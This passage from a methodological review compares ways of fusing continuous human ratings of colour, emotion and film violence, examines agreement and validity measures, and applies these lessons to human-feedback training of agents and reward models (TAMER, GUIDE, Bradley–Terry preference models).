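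The filter model's small lead in Task B should be treated with some caution. Mundnich and colleagues ran the model with four filter widths and reported the most accurate result for each task (a width of 16 for Task A and 32 for Task B). They could choose the best width only because they knew the true colours. The model also started from traces already aligned by Mariooryad and Busso's method, so the comparison mostly tests what the model adds beyond correcting the lag, and it added nothing in Task A.

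### Why comparisons helped in one task and not the other

Triplets reduced the mean squared error of the plain average by 73% in Task A but by 6% in Task B, where the filter model did better than triplets. The difference comes almost entirely from the live ratings. The triplet label correlated with the truth about equally well in both tasks, while the average's correlation was 0.969 on the smooth signal but 0.906 on the one with jumps and flat stretches.

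This is because jumps and flat stretches were much harder for people with a slider. Flat stretches don't suit comparisons either. In simulations with artificial answers, Mundnich and colleagues found Task A harder for the embedding too. They suggest that constant stretches are difficult to place when answers contain mistakes, and that a random sample of frames includes few of the brief extremes. A smooth signal gives raters few chances to overshoot, and Mundnich and colleagues think it also suits the filter model, which assumes that each rating blends recent values.

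Ordinal information can also help with smooth signals. In Task B, the ordinal correction raised the correlation from 0.969 to 0.988, the best result for that task. It reduced the error, measured as 1 − r², by 64% in Task A and 61% in Task B. Comparisons alone were little better than live ratings for the smooth signal, but combining the two worked better than either. This makes sense if live traces capture the shape of a gradual change well and comparisons help fix its level.

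The more recent version, which has raters' traces vote on the direction of change before any averaging, did not repeat this success. In Task B, it matched the plain average on all four measures that Booth and Narayanan report. In Task A, it reached 0.96, against 0.97 for the version that averages first. Voting on direction fits better with the idea that raters' values are unreliable, but it did not improve accuracy on these two signals.

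In Task A, the ordinal correction raised the Pearson correlation from 0.906 to 0.967, but the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of values, fell from 0.946 to 0.939. The correction had improved the spacing of the colour levels but not their order. This may be partly because many moments in Task A have exactly the same true colour. Small movements of the slider put these moments in an arbitrary order, and raising or lowering a whole flat stretch does not change that order. In Task B, both correlations improved.

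### What else changed along with the method

The triplet results do not isolate the effect of comparing instead of rating, because the live raters also had to operate a slider and keep up with a moving signal, while the triplet workers only had to look at three still frames.

The triplet label for Task A also used far more data. It drew on 47,052 answers from 170 people, while the nine live traces, sampled once a second, contain about 2,400 values in total. Some of the improvement might have appeared if the same 170 people had rated still frames from 0 to 1, in random order and without time pressure. Running that experiment with equal spending on ratings and comparisons would show how much of the gain comes from comparison itself.

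The ordinal correction is better evidence on this point because it keeps the live traces and changes only their levels. In Task A, it reduced 1 − r² by 88% as much as full triplets did. Most of the error in the average must therefore have been in the levels that raters gave to different stretches, rather than in their timing or the shape of the changes. But the correction, like the triplets, uses additional judgments, which gives it an advantage over the plain average.

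All the figures in the table describe the same two videos, and every method that uses live ratings drew on the same small group of people. The studies are successive analyses of one experiment, not independent replications. Each video also provides only one signal, so we can't tell how much the results would vary with another sequence of greens. The gap in Task A is large enough to take seriously, but the differences of a few thousandths in Task B are too small.

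### An illusion that most raters share

Ramakrishna and colleagues used colour to study a shared error whose cause is known. In the Helmholtz–Kohlrausch effect, a more saturated colour looks brighter even if its actual brightness is the same. Most people have this illusion, so averaging more brightness ratings cannot remove it, but a model that also uses saturation ratings might. Their joint model is meant to do this by letting each rating depend on both the true brightness and the true saturation.

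In the first test, online workers rated the saturation and brightness of plain images in colours between green and blue. Only the brightness varied in one set of images, and only the saturation in the other. A reference image with fixed values appeared after every ten images and looked to the workers like any other. The joint model estimated saturation better than a model that handled each quality separately, because the workers' brightness ratings rose with saturation and so provided extra evidence about it. The separate model estimated brightness better.

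This shows that a shared error can be informative, but not that the joint model can remove one. Where brightness varied, saturation was constant, so the illusion would have distorted all the brightness ratings in much the same way. Where saturation varied, Ramakrishna and colleagues scored only the saturation estimates.

Their video task was a harder test because saturation and brightness changed at the same time and independently, so the illusion could distort a brightness trace from moment to moment. Ten graduate students rated each quality separately with a mouse-controlled slider. The joint model had no advantage on this task. The two models did about equally well on Pearson correlation, and the separate model had a slightly higher CCC for brightness, though the difference was not significant. Ramakrishna and colleagues think this is because the relation between the two qualities was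 no longer linear, and their model can represent only linear relations.

Even this task was easier in one important way than rating emotion, which can't be calculated exactly from any set of facial or vocal measurements. The models received the red, green and blue values of the screen at each moment, and those three numbers fully determine brightness and saturation.

### One-minute tests of individual raters

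Barthet and colleagues used known signals to screen raters, not to compare fusion methods. In their visual test, the green value of the screen varied between 25 and 255 for one minute while red and blue stayed fixed. In their auditory test, a tone varied between 50 and 470 Hz while the screen stayed black. Raters tracked each signal with a mouse wheel on an unbounded scale.

Their main score was signed differential agreement, which compares two series one step at a time. A step counts as +1 if both series rise, both fall or both stay the same, and as −1 otherwise. The score is the average over all steps, so 0 means that half of them match. The table gives the group means for ten researchers and ten crowd workers, with the matching share of steps calculated from them:

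| Test | Researchers: score | Steps matched | Crowd workers: score | Steps matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.09 | 55% | −0.30 | 35% |
| Pitch | 0.20 | 60% | −0.34 | 33% |

The crowd workers were the best ten of 25 recruits, chosen by their scores on these two tests. Researchers who did well on one test also did well on the other (a correlation of 0.89). For crowd workers, the correlation was not significant (−0.29). Barthet and colleagues suggest that some crowd workers had poor speakers or were listening to music, and they recommend using both tests for online work.

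The researchers' scores look surprisingly poor for such an easy task, given the claim that people are reliable about the direction of change. This is partly because the measure doesn't only count turns in the wrong direction as mismatches. If brightness rises smoothly but the rater turns the wheel in clicks, the trace is flat between clicks and those steps count as mismatches. A lag of a second or two also produces mismatches around every turning point. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that someone moved the wheel the wrong way most of the time.

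The same measure gave a higher figure when the researchers rated how engaging game videos were. Their average agreement with the median of their colleagues' traces was 0.30, which corresponds to agreement on 65% of steps. Engagement is probably not easier to judge than brightness. A more likely explanation is that people who respond late and pause between movements resemble one another more than they resemble a smooth signal. These shared habits lower their agreement with a known signal but can raise their agreement with other people. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but the explanation is tentative because there were only ten people and the margins of error were wide.

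For the same reason, a rater who passes a screening test may still make errors that averaging won't cancel. The test can identify people who are inattentive or have faulty equipment, because their errors are large and mostly not shared with other raters. If everyone overshoots equally, their scores will be similar and the test won't flag anyone. A team could make better use of the same minute of data by subtracting the known signal from each rater's trace and correlating what remains, which would give an estimate of ρ for its own raters and equipment before the main task begins.

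### From colour to emotion

The shared errors in Task A probably also occur in ratings of emotion, because overshooting, correcting and losing track of earlier levels come from using a slider in real time and aren't specific to rating green. Inconsistency over time may well be worse for emotion, since raters can remember a shade of green more easily than the level of sadness they rated 0.6.

Ratings of emotion also contain disagreement that colour ratings lack, because people can interpret the same expression differently. This makes raters' errors less similar, so ρ should be lower for emotion, but it does not make the average more accurate. In Task A, if one rater's trace has a variance of 1, the estimates above give an error variance of about 0.35, of which 0.12 is shared. Suppose personal interpretation adds another 0.60. The correlation between errors falls from 0.33 to about 0.12, but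 the shared part is still 0.12, and averaging cannot reduce it.

The colour tests may be too strict in one respect. If the green that people perceive follows a different curve from the numbers in the file, the tests count the difference as an error. A study of how emotional a speaker seems to listeners has no such file, and a curve that all listeners share would be part of what the study is meant to measure. Overshoot and false corrections would still be errors, because they misreport what the rater perceived.

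In *Fusing annotations with majority vote triplet embeddings*, Booth, Mundnich and Narayanan (2018) made the one direct attempt to extend the approach from colour to emotion. They tested a related method on colour signals with known values, then applied it to the RECOLA calls. The new emotion labels were easier to predict from features of the recordings, especially for valence. This is encouraging, but as with the earlier tests of lag correction, a label can become more predictable without becoming more accurate, and the study could measure accuracy only for colour.

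How much shared errors matter depends on how the construct changes. Film violence seems closer to Task A, because Booth and Narayanan describe traces with many long periods in which raters perceived no change. A conversation whose mood shifts gradually is more like Task B, where averaging nine lag-corrected traces was about as accurate as collecting 13,862 comparisons.

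## Checking a reference label when the truth is unknown

Unlike the colour of a green screen, the violence of a film scene has no measurable true value to compare a label with. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence: how closely the raters agree, whether the label fits other measurements of the same recordings, and how well a model can predict it. Booth and Narayanan distinguish reliability, which means that repeated measurement gives consistent results, from validity, which means that evidence supports using the results for a particular purpose. They found that many studies of traces report agreement but few examine validity.

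### Cronbach's alpha and the number of raters

Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of agreement, comes from research on questionnaires. It measures whether a set of questions captures the same concept, though a handbook chapter from AgreeStat notes that people often read it as agreement among respondents. For traces, the raters take the place of the questions:

α = k·c̄ / (v̄ + (k − 1)·c̄)

Here k is the number of raters, v̄ is the average variance of a rater's trace, and c̄ is the average covariance between two raters' traces. If all the traces have the same variance, alpha depends only on k and the average correlation r̄ between raters, and we can solve for that correlation:

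r̄ = α / (k − (k − 1)α)

Martinez-Lucas and colleagues report an alpha of 0.849 for the MSP-Conversation valence labels and describe the agreement as good. With six raters, the average correlation between two raters is 0.849 / (6 − 5 × 0.849), or about 0.48, so one rater's trace explains only about 23% of the variance in another's. The alphas of 0.758 for arousal and 0.745 for dominance correspond to average correlations of 0.34 and 0.33. If the calculation included more than six raters, all three correlations would be lower.

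(The paper describes k as the number of samples, about 3,000 for a five-minute recording. This must be a slip, because with k = 3,000 an average correlation of 0.01 would already give an alpha of 0.97.)

The high alpha describes the average of six traces, in which individual errors have partly cancelled. That is the right thing to describe, since the average is the label. But a fixed threshold for alpha demands much less of a large group than of a small one. The table shows the average correlation that gives an alpha of 0.7:

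| Raters | Average correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

The number of raters also affects attempts to judge individual raters. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues calculated alpha with and without each rater, and considered a rater reliable if including them raised it. Only two raters lowered alpha for valence, one for arousal and none for dominance. However, adding a rater tends to raise alpha even if that person agrees with the others less than they agree with each other. Five raters whose ratings all correlate at 0.48 have an alpha of 0.82, and adding a sixth who correlates at only 0.40 with each of them raises it to 0.83. Correlating each rater with the average of the others would avoid this problem.

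### Offsets and the choice of measure

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, divides the variance of all the ratings into three parts: differences between moments (M), differences between raters' general levels (R), and the remaining error (E). The share due to differences between moments can then ignore raters' offsets or count them as disagreement:

ICC ignoring offsets = M / (M + E)

ICC counting offsets = M / (M + R + E)

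These formulas are for a single rater. For the average of k raters, R and E are each divided by k. The version for the average that ignores offsets equals Cronbach's alpha if every rater rated every moment.

Some of the verbal labels for agreement are too inconsistent to rely on. Booth and Narayanan cite one convention that calls an alpha above 0.7 "acceptable" and another that calls an ICC of 0.6 "good", even though this version of the ICC equals alpha.

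The ICC of an average can be close to 1 even if individual raters differ considerably. In DynAMoS, a collection of emotional responses to film clips, about 100 people gave overall ratings of how negative each clip made them feel. The average had an ICC of 0.992, which implies about 0.55 for a single person. Another 100 people would probably produce nearly the same average, but the average would predict one viewer's response less precisely.

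Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

For interval data, D_observed is the average squared difference between two raters' values at the same moment. D_expected is the average squared difference between any two values in the data, regardless of when they were recorded. The measure can handle missing ratings. Other versions replace the squared difference with one suited to ordered or unordered categories.

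Consider the earlier trace A (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and a second trace that is always two points higher. The squared difference at each moment is 4, and the average over all pairs of the ten values is 6.67, so Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 4/6.67, or 0.40. The other measures differ widely:

| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | 1.00 |
| ICC for one rater, ignoring offsets | 1.00 |
| ICC for one rater, counting offsets | 0.56 |
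| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 |

Researchers who will standardise the traces before fusing them have little reason to penalise this offset. If the label's level matters, as it does for a model scored on CCC, the lower figures are more relevant.

### Agreement about direction

Signed differential agreement, or SDA, the step-by-step score from the one-minute screening tests, ignores both offsets and scale. Booth and Narayanan introduced it in *Fifty shades of green* because they thought the usual measures misjudged agreement about the shape of a trace. For two traces x and y with N values each,

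SDA = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ δ(t)

where δ(t) is +1 for a matching step, including one on which both traces stay flat, and −1 for any other.

Booth and Narayanan compare agreement measures on two artificial traces that always change in the same direction. SDA is 1.0, but Cronbach's alpha is −0.18, the ICC is −0.15 and Krippendorff's alpha is −0.50. They argue that SDA is right here because it matches people's opinions of the two traces.

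That depends on what the label is for. Consider this simpler pair:

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Rater 2 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

The traces rise and fall together at every step, so SDA is 1.0, but their Pearson correlation is −0.51. The first rater thinks the recording became much more intense overall, while the second thinks it became less intense. SDA misses this disagreement, which would matter in a study of how mood develops over a conversation.

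SDA is also sensitive to tiny movements. Suppose two raters are recorded once a second for a minute, and both mark a rise over the first ten seconds and then hold the slider still. SDA is 1.0. If one rater's hand trembles by a thousandth of the scale at every step, all fifty flat steps become mismatches and SDA falls to (10 − 50)/60, or −0.67, while Pearson correlation hardly changes. If both hands tremble, about half the flat steps match by chance and SDA is about 0.17.

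The sampling rate can matter just as much. Suppose both raters mark a steady rise of 0.1 per second, and each stored value has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. At one value per second, nearly every step goes up in both traces, and SDA is close to 1. At ten values per second, each step should rise by only 0.01, so the error turns many of the rises into falls. Only 64% of the steps in each trace then go up, and the expected SDA is 0.08.

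With a keyboard or mouse wheel, faster sampling raises SDA instead, because the trace is flat between presses and steps on which both traces are flat count as agreement. If one rater presses "up" once in a minute and another presses "down" at the same moment, SDA is 0.97 at one value a second and 0.997 at ten, even though their only judgments were opposite. SDA values are therefore hard to interpret without the sampling rate, the smallest change that counts and the share of steps on which both traces are flat.

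Differences in processing may explain why two studies that apparently shared raters reported very different scores. For *GameVibe*, Barthet, Kaselimi and colleagues (2024) had twenty people track brightness and pitch before rating their engagement with game videos. With one-second windows, the average SDA with the known signals was 0.43. They also say that their earlier study of screening tests used the first two of the four sessions, so ten of the raters were apparently the researchers who averaged only 0.09 and 0.20 in that study. If those ten kept the same scores, the other ten would have needed an average of about 0.7, which seems less likely than a difference in processing.

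### Shared error raises agreement

All of these measures compare raters with one another, so a mistake that raters share counts as agreement. Suppose that six traces each have a variance of 1, of which 0.48 comes from the true signal and 0.52 from independent errors. Alpha is then 0.85, and the average of the traces correlates at 0.92 with the truth. If 0.20 of the 0.52 error variance becomes common to all six raters, perhaps because they learned the same habit in training, each rater is as accurate as before, but alpha rises to 0.93 while the average's correlation with the truth falls to 0.81.

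This is why high agreement in the green-screen tests did not guarantee an accurate label. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) argues more generally that agreement alone should not define the correct labels for educational data.

Low agreement is a more useful warning, although it can also come from real differences in perception. In the GameVibe data, people who followed the known signals more closely tended to produce engagement traces more similar to other people's (the correlation between SDA on the tests and average distance from the other raters was −0.56). This suggests that some disagreement about engagement comes from carelessness or poor control of the mouse wheel. But there were only twenty raters, and two who did badly on the tests were also unusually far from their groups, so they may account for much of the correlation.

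Filtering by agreement can also go wrong. A third rater failed the known-signal tests, but the stricter of Barthet and colleagues' two filters removed none of that rater's thirty engagement traces. For one video of the game *Superhot*, the same filter removed all five traces, leaving nothing to fuse.

### Film violence and published ratings

Booth and Narayanan's study of film violence is the most direct attempt to check competing fusion methods against outside evidence. They used ratings from Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews films for families and scores their violence from 1 to 5. They chose the shortest film with each score among the top-grossing films of 2018 and 2019: *The Hustle* (1), *Good Boys* (2), *The Peanut Butter Falcon* (3), *The Possession of Hannah Grace* (4) and *Rambo: Last Blood* (5).

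The researchers cut each film into clips of about ten minutes at scene changes. Ten online workers rated each clip with the arrow keys, after reading instructions and practising on a short video. The scale ran from −100 to 100, but the workers couldn't see the numbers. The researchers then split each clip's raters into two clusters and kept only the cluster whose members agreed more closely, as measured by SDA.

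They made two labels for each film from the selected traces. One was the plain average. The other came from their ordinal method, which based its values on 20,000 pairwise comparisons of excerpts from the flat stretches. They stopped collecting comparisons when the Spearman correlation between successive versions of this second label exceeded 0.8 for every film.

To compare the labels with the published ratings, Booth and Narayanan reduced each film's label to a single number, using its minimum, maximum, mean, median or sum. With all five, the ordinal label had a higher Spearman correlation with the ratings than the averaged label did. For the maximum, which they consider closest to the purpose of a violence rating, the correlation was 0.95 for the ordinal label and 0.15 for the averaged label. Live raters had gone close to the top of the scale in every film, although the instructions reserved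 the top for extreme violence, so the averaged label hardly distinguished the most violent moment of a comedy from that of *Rambo*.

This is good evidence that untrained workers' live ratings were a poor basis for comparing these films, but much weaker evidence about fusion in general. There are only five data points. Without ties, a Spearman correlation for five films can change only in steps of 0.1, so both reported figures must involve ties. A value of 0.95 results if two pairs of films tie and the order is otherwise right. A random ranking with the same ties would do this well about 3% of the time. The five ways of summarising a film all use the same label, so they are not independent tests. The researchers also did not preregister the analysis.

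The two methods also used different information. The ordinal label drew on direct comparisons between films, which is what the check tests. If the five films supplied similar numbers of excerpts, about 16,000 of the 20,000 comparisons were between different films. The live raters judged each clip separately, and nothing linked one group's use of the scale to another's. A fairer test would use some of the comparisons to adjust the level of each clip's average rating, leaving it otherwise unchanged.

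The check also doesn't test whether either label follows violence from moment to moment. The minimum, maximum, mean, median and sum don't depend on the order of the values, so shuffling the ordinal label's values within each film would leave the correlation at 0.95. Booth and Narayanan acknowledge that they validated only these summaries.

The timing may also be unreliable. Agreement between the selected traces was low or even negative for some clips, which Booth and Narayanan take as a sign that the raters had no consensus about how violence changed. The selection rule may have contributed. Two workers who stopped pressing keys would have an SDA of 1.0 with each other. Two attentive workers who each marked thirty rises in ten minutes, half of them in the same second as the other's, would have an SDA of 0.90, so the rule could favour the inattentive pair.

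The ordinal label might have ranked the films correctly even if the traces had been useless, because its values came from people comparing excerpts. Repeating the comparisons with excerpts cut at random places would show how much the traces contributed. Workers may also have recognised some films or judged excerpts partly by genre. The result for the minimum makes this more plausible, since even a very violent film has peaceful moments, so its minimum should be a poor measure of how violent it is.

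### Rating the same speech in two ways

The MSP-Conversation recordings allow a check with far more data, because 12,555 of their speaking turns also belong to an older collection. There, people heard each turn on its own and gave it a single rating for each quality. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues averaged each rater's trace over the same turn, then averaged over raters. The correlations between these averages and the single ratings, mentioned earlier, ranged from 0.44 for dominance to 0.53 for arousal.

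These correlations are modest for two measurements of the same speech. Random error probably explains only part of the gap. If the traces' reliability for valence is 0.85 and we assume 0.80 for the single ratings, two labels that measured the same thing would correlate at about 0.82, compared with the observed 0.46.

Raters of the full conversations agreed with one another most about valence, but their labels matched the single ratings best for arousal. Context could explain this. "That's just great" may sound pleasant on its own and bitter after an argument, so people who heard the argument could agree closely about the remark's valence and still differ from people who didn't. Context would affect arousal less, because a loud voice sounds aroused whether or not the listener heard the argument.

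If so, the correlation for valence may be low because the two collections measure different things: how a turn sounds in isolation and how it sounds in a conversation. The traces aren't necessarily wrong. Martinez-Lucas, Lin and Busso (2022), in *Analyzing Continuous-Time and Sentence-Level Annotations for Speech Emotion Recognition*, note that researchers commonly derive sentence labels by averaging traces. These correlations are a reason not to treat such labels as interchangeable with ratings of separate sentences.

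People who rate a whole recording afterwards may also give a rating that differs from the average of continuous ratings. *Comparing Continuous and Retrospective Emotion Ratings in Remote VR Study* (2024) found a significant difference in valence for three of four types of video, with the continuous averages closer to the middle of the scale. The two formats used different rating interfaces, but the interface alone is unlikely to be the cause because the same pattern did not appear for arousal. One frightening moment may dominate a viewer's memory of a video but barely change the average of the continuous ratings.

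Which rating format produces more agreement can depend on how agreement is calculated. In *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, the same six people gave both traces and summary ratings for goal conduciveness. The researchers found higher agreement for traces when they calculated correlations within short sequences (0.57 against 0.49), but higher agreement for summaries when they calculated them over whole sessions (0.56 against 0.48).

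### A check from moment to moment

*Emo-FilM* (Morgenroth, Moia and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing how a label changes over time. Usually four people rated each of 50 qualities of emotional experience throughout 14 short films, and the researchers standardised and averaged their traces. A separate group of 30 people watched the films in a brain scanner. Afterwards they rewatched 292 clips of about seven seconds each and rated each clip after seeing it. These ratings involved no live reaction lag or continuous slider movement, so they should not share the errors that these cause in the traces.

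The researchers filled the gaps between clips with straight lines and compared the result with the label. The average correlation was 0.41, which they describe as comparable to the average of 0.39 between individual raters. This comparison is too generous, because 0.41 is a correlation between two averages, while 0.39 is between single raters. Four raters whose average correlation is 0.39 have an alpha of 0.72. If the clip ratings were as reliable as the traces and measured the same thing, the correlation between the two averages should also be about 0.72.

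The shortfall could have several causes. The clips covered only a fifth of the films' length, so much of the comparison series consisted of straight lines. Watching a film a second time may also change the viewer's response, and the live raters may share some of the errors in the traces. The study can't separate these causes, but comparing only the moments that both groups rated would remove the first.

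When live raters agreed more about a quality, their ratings of it also tended to match the clip ratings better, with a correlation of 0.63 across qualities. Low agreement was therefore a useful sign that a label might not match other people's ratings.

### Why an easily predicted label may be wrong

Researchers often judge a label by how well a model can predict it from the recording. This is somewhat useful, because no model can predict pure noise in recordings it hasn't seen. But changes that make a label less accurate can also make it easier to predict.

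Suppose a set of audio features explains 30% of the variance in the true arousal of some recordings. A perfect label would then have a predictable share of 30%. Suppose a second label takes half its variance from true arousal and half from the loudness of background music, which is unrelated to arousal but fully predictable from the features. Its predictable share is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 100%, or 65%. This is more than twice the perfect label's share, although the second label's correlation with true arousal is only 0.71, compared with 1 for the perfect label.

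Fusing ratings with features can introduce this kind of error directly, but the raters can also introduce it. For example, Martinez-Lucas and colleagues found that strongly primed ratings were easier to predict than ordinary ones.

Prediction is also less independent of agreement than it seems. The best general model for MSP-Conversation, trained on one quality at a time, had these scores on two test sets:

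| Test set and quality | Cronbach's alpha | CCC of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| First set, valence | 0.821 | 0.676 |
| First set, arousal | 0.705 | 0.669 |
| First set, dominance | 0.673 | 0.517 |
| Second set, valence | 0.736 | 0.589 |
| Second set, arousal | 0.633 | 0.488 |
| Second set, dominance | 0.543 | 0.379 |

The two columns rank the six cases almost identically, as expected, because random error in a label lowers both agreement and the best score a model can reach. But an error that all the raters share and that varies with the sound would raise both. High scores in the two columns are therefore not separate pieces of evidence that the label is valid.

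The risk grows when researchers choose a label by how well a model predicts it. *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* used the ways of forming labels that had performed best in the team's earlier study. This is practical for building a recogniser, but the resulting scores can't show that those labels are closer to what people perceived.

Prediction is a more informative check if every method is tested on the same target. Researchers could train one model on averaged labels and another on ordinal labels, then find pairs of new excerpts that the two models put in opposite orders. People who had not helped to make either label could say which excerpt in each pair was more intense. If these judges didn't share the original raters' mistakes, the better label for ordering excerpts would be the one used to train the model that matched their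 answers more often.

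## What the failures imply for training on human feedback

Human judgments are also used to train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model is trained further to behave in ways the reward model scores highly. Errors can do more harm here than in a reference label for emotion, because training pushes the model towards behaviour whose reward is too high. Timing errors have their closest counterpart in live feedback, where a person rewards an agent as it acts.

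### Spreading a late reward over earlier actions

If an agent acts several times a second, a person's reward for a good move arrives after several later moves, and a simple learning rule credits the wrong move. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) proposed a remedy as part of TAMER, a system in which a trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict these signals and chooses the action with the highest predicted approval.

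TAMER spreads each signal over recent actions according to how likely each is to be the one the trainer meant. Let f(x) be the probability density of a delay of x seconds. An action that began t₂ seconds before the signal and ended t₁ seconds before it receives the credit

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₁ to x = t₂

In one of Knox and Stone's tasks, a simulated car had to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb out. It acted about every 0.15 seconds. They assumed that the trainer's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so the density in that range is 1/0.4, or 2.5 per second. If a signal arrives just as an action ends, the credit is as follows:

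| Action | Seconds before the signal | Part between 0.2 and 0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0–0.15 | None | 0 |
| One before | 0.15–0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Two before | 0.30–0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Three before | 0.45–0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The agent weights its descriptions of these actions by their credits, combines them, predicts the reward for the combination, and uses the error to adjust its model. The action the trainer meant gets at most 37.5% of the credit. Over many signals, a good action should still stand out, because the actions around it vary. But a useless action that always comes just before a good one will keep getting part of the good one's reward.

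Nineteen people trained the car. Early in training, their agents did better on average than agents that learned from the task's own score. This shows that live feedback can work at this speed, but we can't tell how much spreading the credit contributed, because the comparison agents had no trainer.

### Trainers who wait for the result

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) tested the delay distribution in a small study with the video game *Bowling*. It replaced TAMER's simple model with a neural network and gave equal credit to delays from about 0.2 to 4 seconds. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, and six of the agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Eight people trained agents with a gamma distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, which favours short delays, and those agents did worse.

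According to Warnell and colleagues, the likely reason is that trainers waited to see how many pins fell. Their feedback usually came two to four seconds after the throw or spin that decided the result. The gamma distribution (shape 2.0, scale 0.28 seconds) gives only about 1% of the credit to that period, while the uniform distribution gives it just over half.

The delay in live feedback can therefore include both the trainer's reaction time and the time an action takes to show its effect. This is a reason not to borrow the three-second shift from emotion research, and it means the right delay distribution depends on the task. Even so, *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) used the same gamma distribution, following Knox and Stone's suggestion. A review, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), called the best choice unclear and largely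 unexplored.

### Continuous live feedback with one constant shift

The training feedback most like a rater's trace comes from *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024). Trainers hovered a mouse over a window to rate continuously how well they thought the agent was doing. The system shifted their feedback back in time by two seconds for a bowling game and by one second for two maze games, in which the agent had to find a treasure or catch an opponent. Zhang and colleagues chose these shifts after trying the tasks themselves. They note that delay varies between people, but they used the same shifts for everyone.

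Fifty adults with no experience of the tasks trained agents for ten minutes each. The system added their feedback to the game's own reward, and a network that had learned to imitate each trainer then gave feedback in the trainer's place. In the maze games, the success rate was up to 30% higher than with the same learning algorithm and no human feedback. Averaged over all fifty trainers, the success rate was up to 40 points higher than with an adapted version of Deep TAMER. In the bowling game, all methods did about equally well.

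These results show that the feedback was useful, but they don't show that a constant shift is good enough. The adapted Deep TAMER also learned without the game's reward and used a different kind of feedback, so its lower scores can't be attributed to how it handled delay. Timing may have mattered, since people who did better on a reflex test tended to train better agents for the chasing game. Zhang and colleagues think this is because quick feedback matched the agent's actions more closely.

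Research on continuous rating traces also casts doubt on using a constant shift, because a rater's lag changes from one event to the next. If the same is true of people training agents, a constant shift will assign some of the approval meant for a good turn to the dead end that follows it. A direct test would be to train agents on the same stored feedback with no shift, with one shift for all trainers, and with a separate shift for each trainer.

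Feedback on finished answers doesn't have the reaction lag of continuous ratings. A person comparing two chatbot answers can read both before choosing, and the software stores the choice with the answers, however long the person takes. But the choice doesn't show which sentence in a long answer led to it.

### A strict rater or a poor answer?

Numerical ratings of answers have the same problem of scale as traces. Suppose two people would rate two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 as follows:

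| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 5 |
| Answer B | 2 | 4 |

Suppose a strict rater and a lenient rater both think A is better than B. The strict rater sees only A and gives it a 3, while the lenient rater sees only B and gives it a 4. A reward model trained on these pooled scores without rater identities will learn that B is better.

Comparisons avoid this because each person judges both answers by the same standard. The usual reward model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, comes from the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

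P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two answers have equal scores, the probability that a person chooses either one is one half, and an answer that leads by 1 has a 73% probability of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the scores matters, so if a strict rater subtracts a point from both answers, the point cancels. A rater who exaggerates differences will also make the same choice as one who understates them.

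People still disagree when they compare answers. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), three to five people judged which of two answers was better and by how much. Their agreement was 0.489, which the paper calls moderate. The team excluded the 22% of cases in which opposing judgments averaged out to no preference. This removes noise from the training data, but also cases in which people really wanted different things.

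### Turning live scores into comparisons

A person's standards can also change while they give feedback. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as an agent improves. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for such changes in the feedback from the fifty GUIDE trainers and found pairs of moments, well apart in time, when the agent did almost the same thing but received very different scores. A changing standard could explain this, but so could late or careless feedback. The evidence for a changing standard would be stronger if the difference in scores grew with the time between the moments.

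Ji and Chen's remedy resembles the ordinal methods for traces. They assumed that a trainer's standard holds steady for about five seconds, or ten consecutive scores. They compared each score with the other nine, which gives 45 pairs, and counted a pair as a tie if the scores differed by less than 5% of the range. They then trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on each person's pairs and used it to continue training that person's agent.

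With the fifteen trainers who did best on a set of cognitive tests, converting scores to comparisons worked better than learning from the raw scores in all three games. With all fifty trainers, it did slightly worse than raw scores in the treasure game, so the conversion did not make up for poor feedback. It doesn't correct delay either, because comparisons made from late scores are just as late.

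Combining the personal reward models helped more. A second version took a vote of all fifty models on each pair and trained a new model on the share of votes for each side. This gave the best results with both groups of trainers, and in the two maze games it did better than an expert-designed reward. Training a single model on everyone's comparisons from the start worked better for bowling but not for the maze games. These results are good evidence that modeling people separately before combining them can help, and they are what we would expect if much of the error was specific to each person.

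### Estimating each rater's scale

Where only numerical ratings exist, a model can estimate how each person uses the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, did this for 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The method leaves the reward model unchanged and fits a straight line for each rater:

rating = αₐ · reward + βₐ + error

The slope αₐ and the offset βₐ play the same parts as scale and bias in a trace. Many people had given only a few ratings, so Raj moved each estimate towards the average for all raters. The weight on a person's own estimate is

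ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

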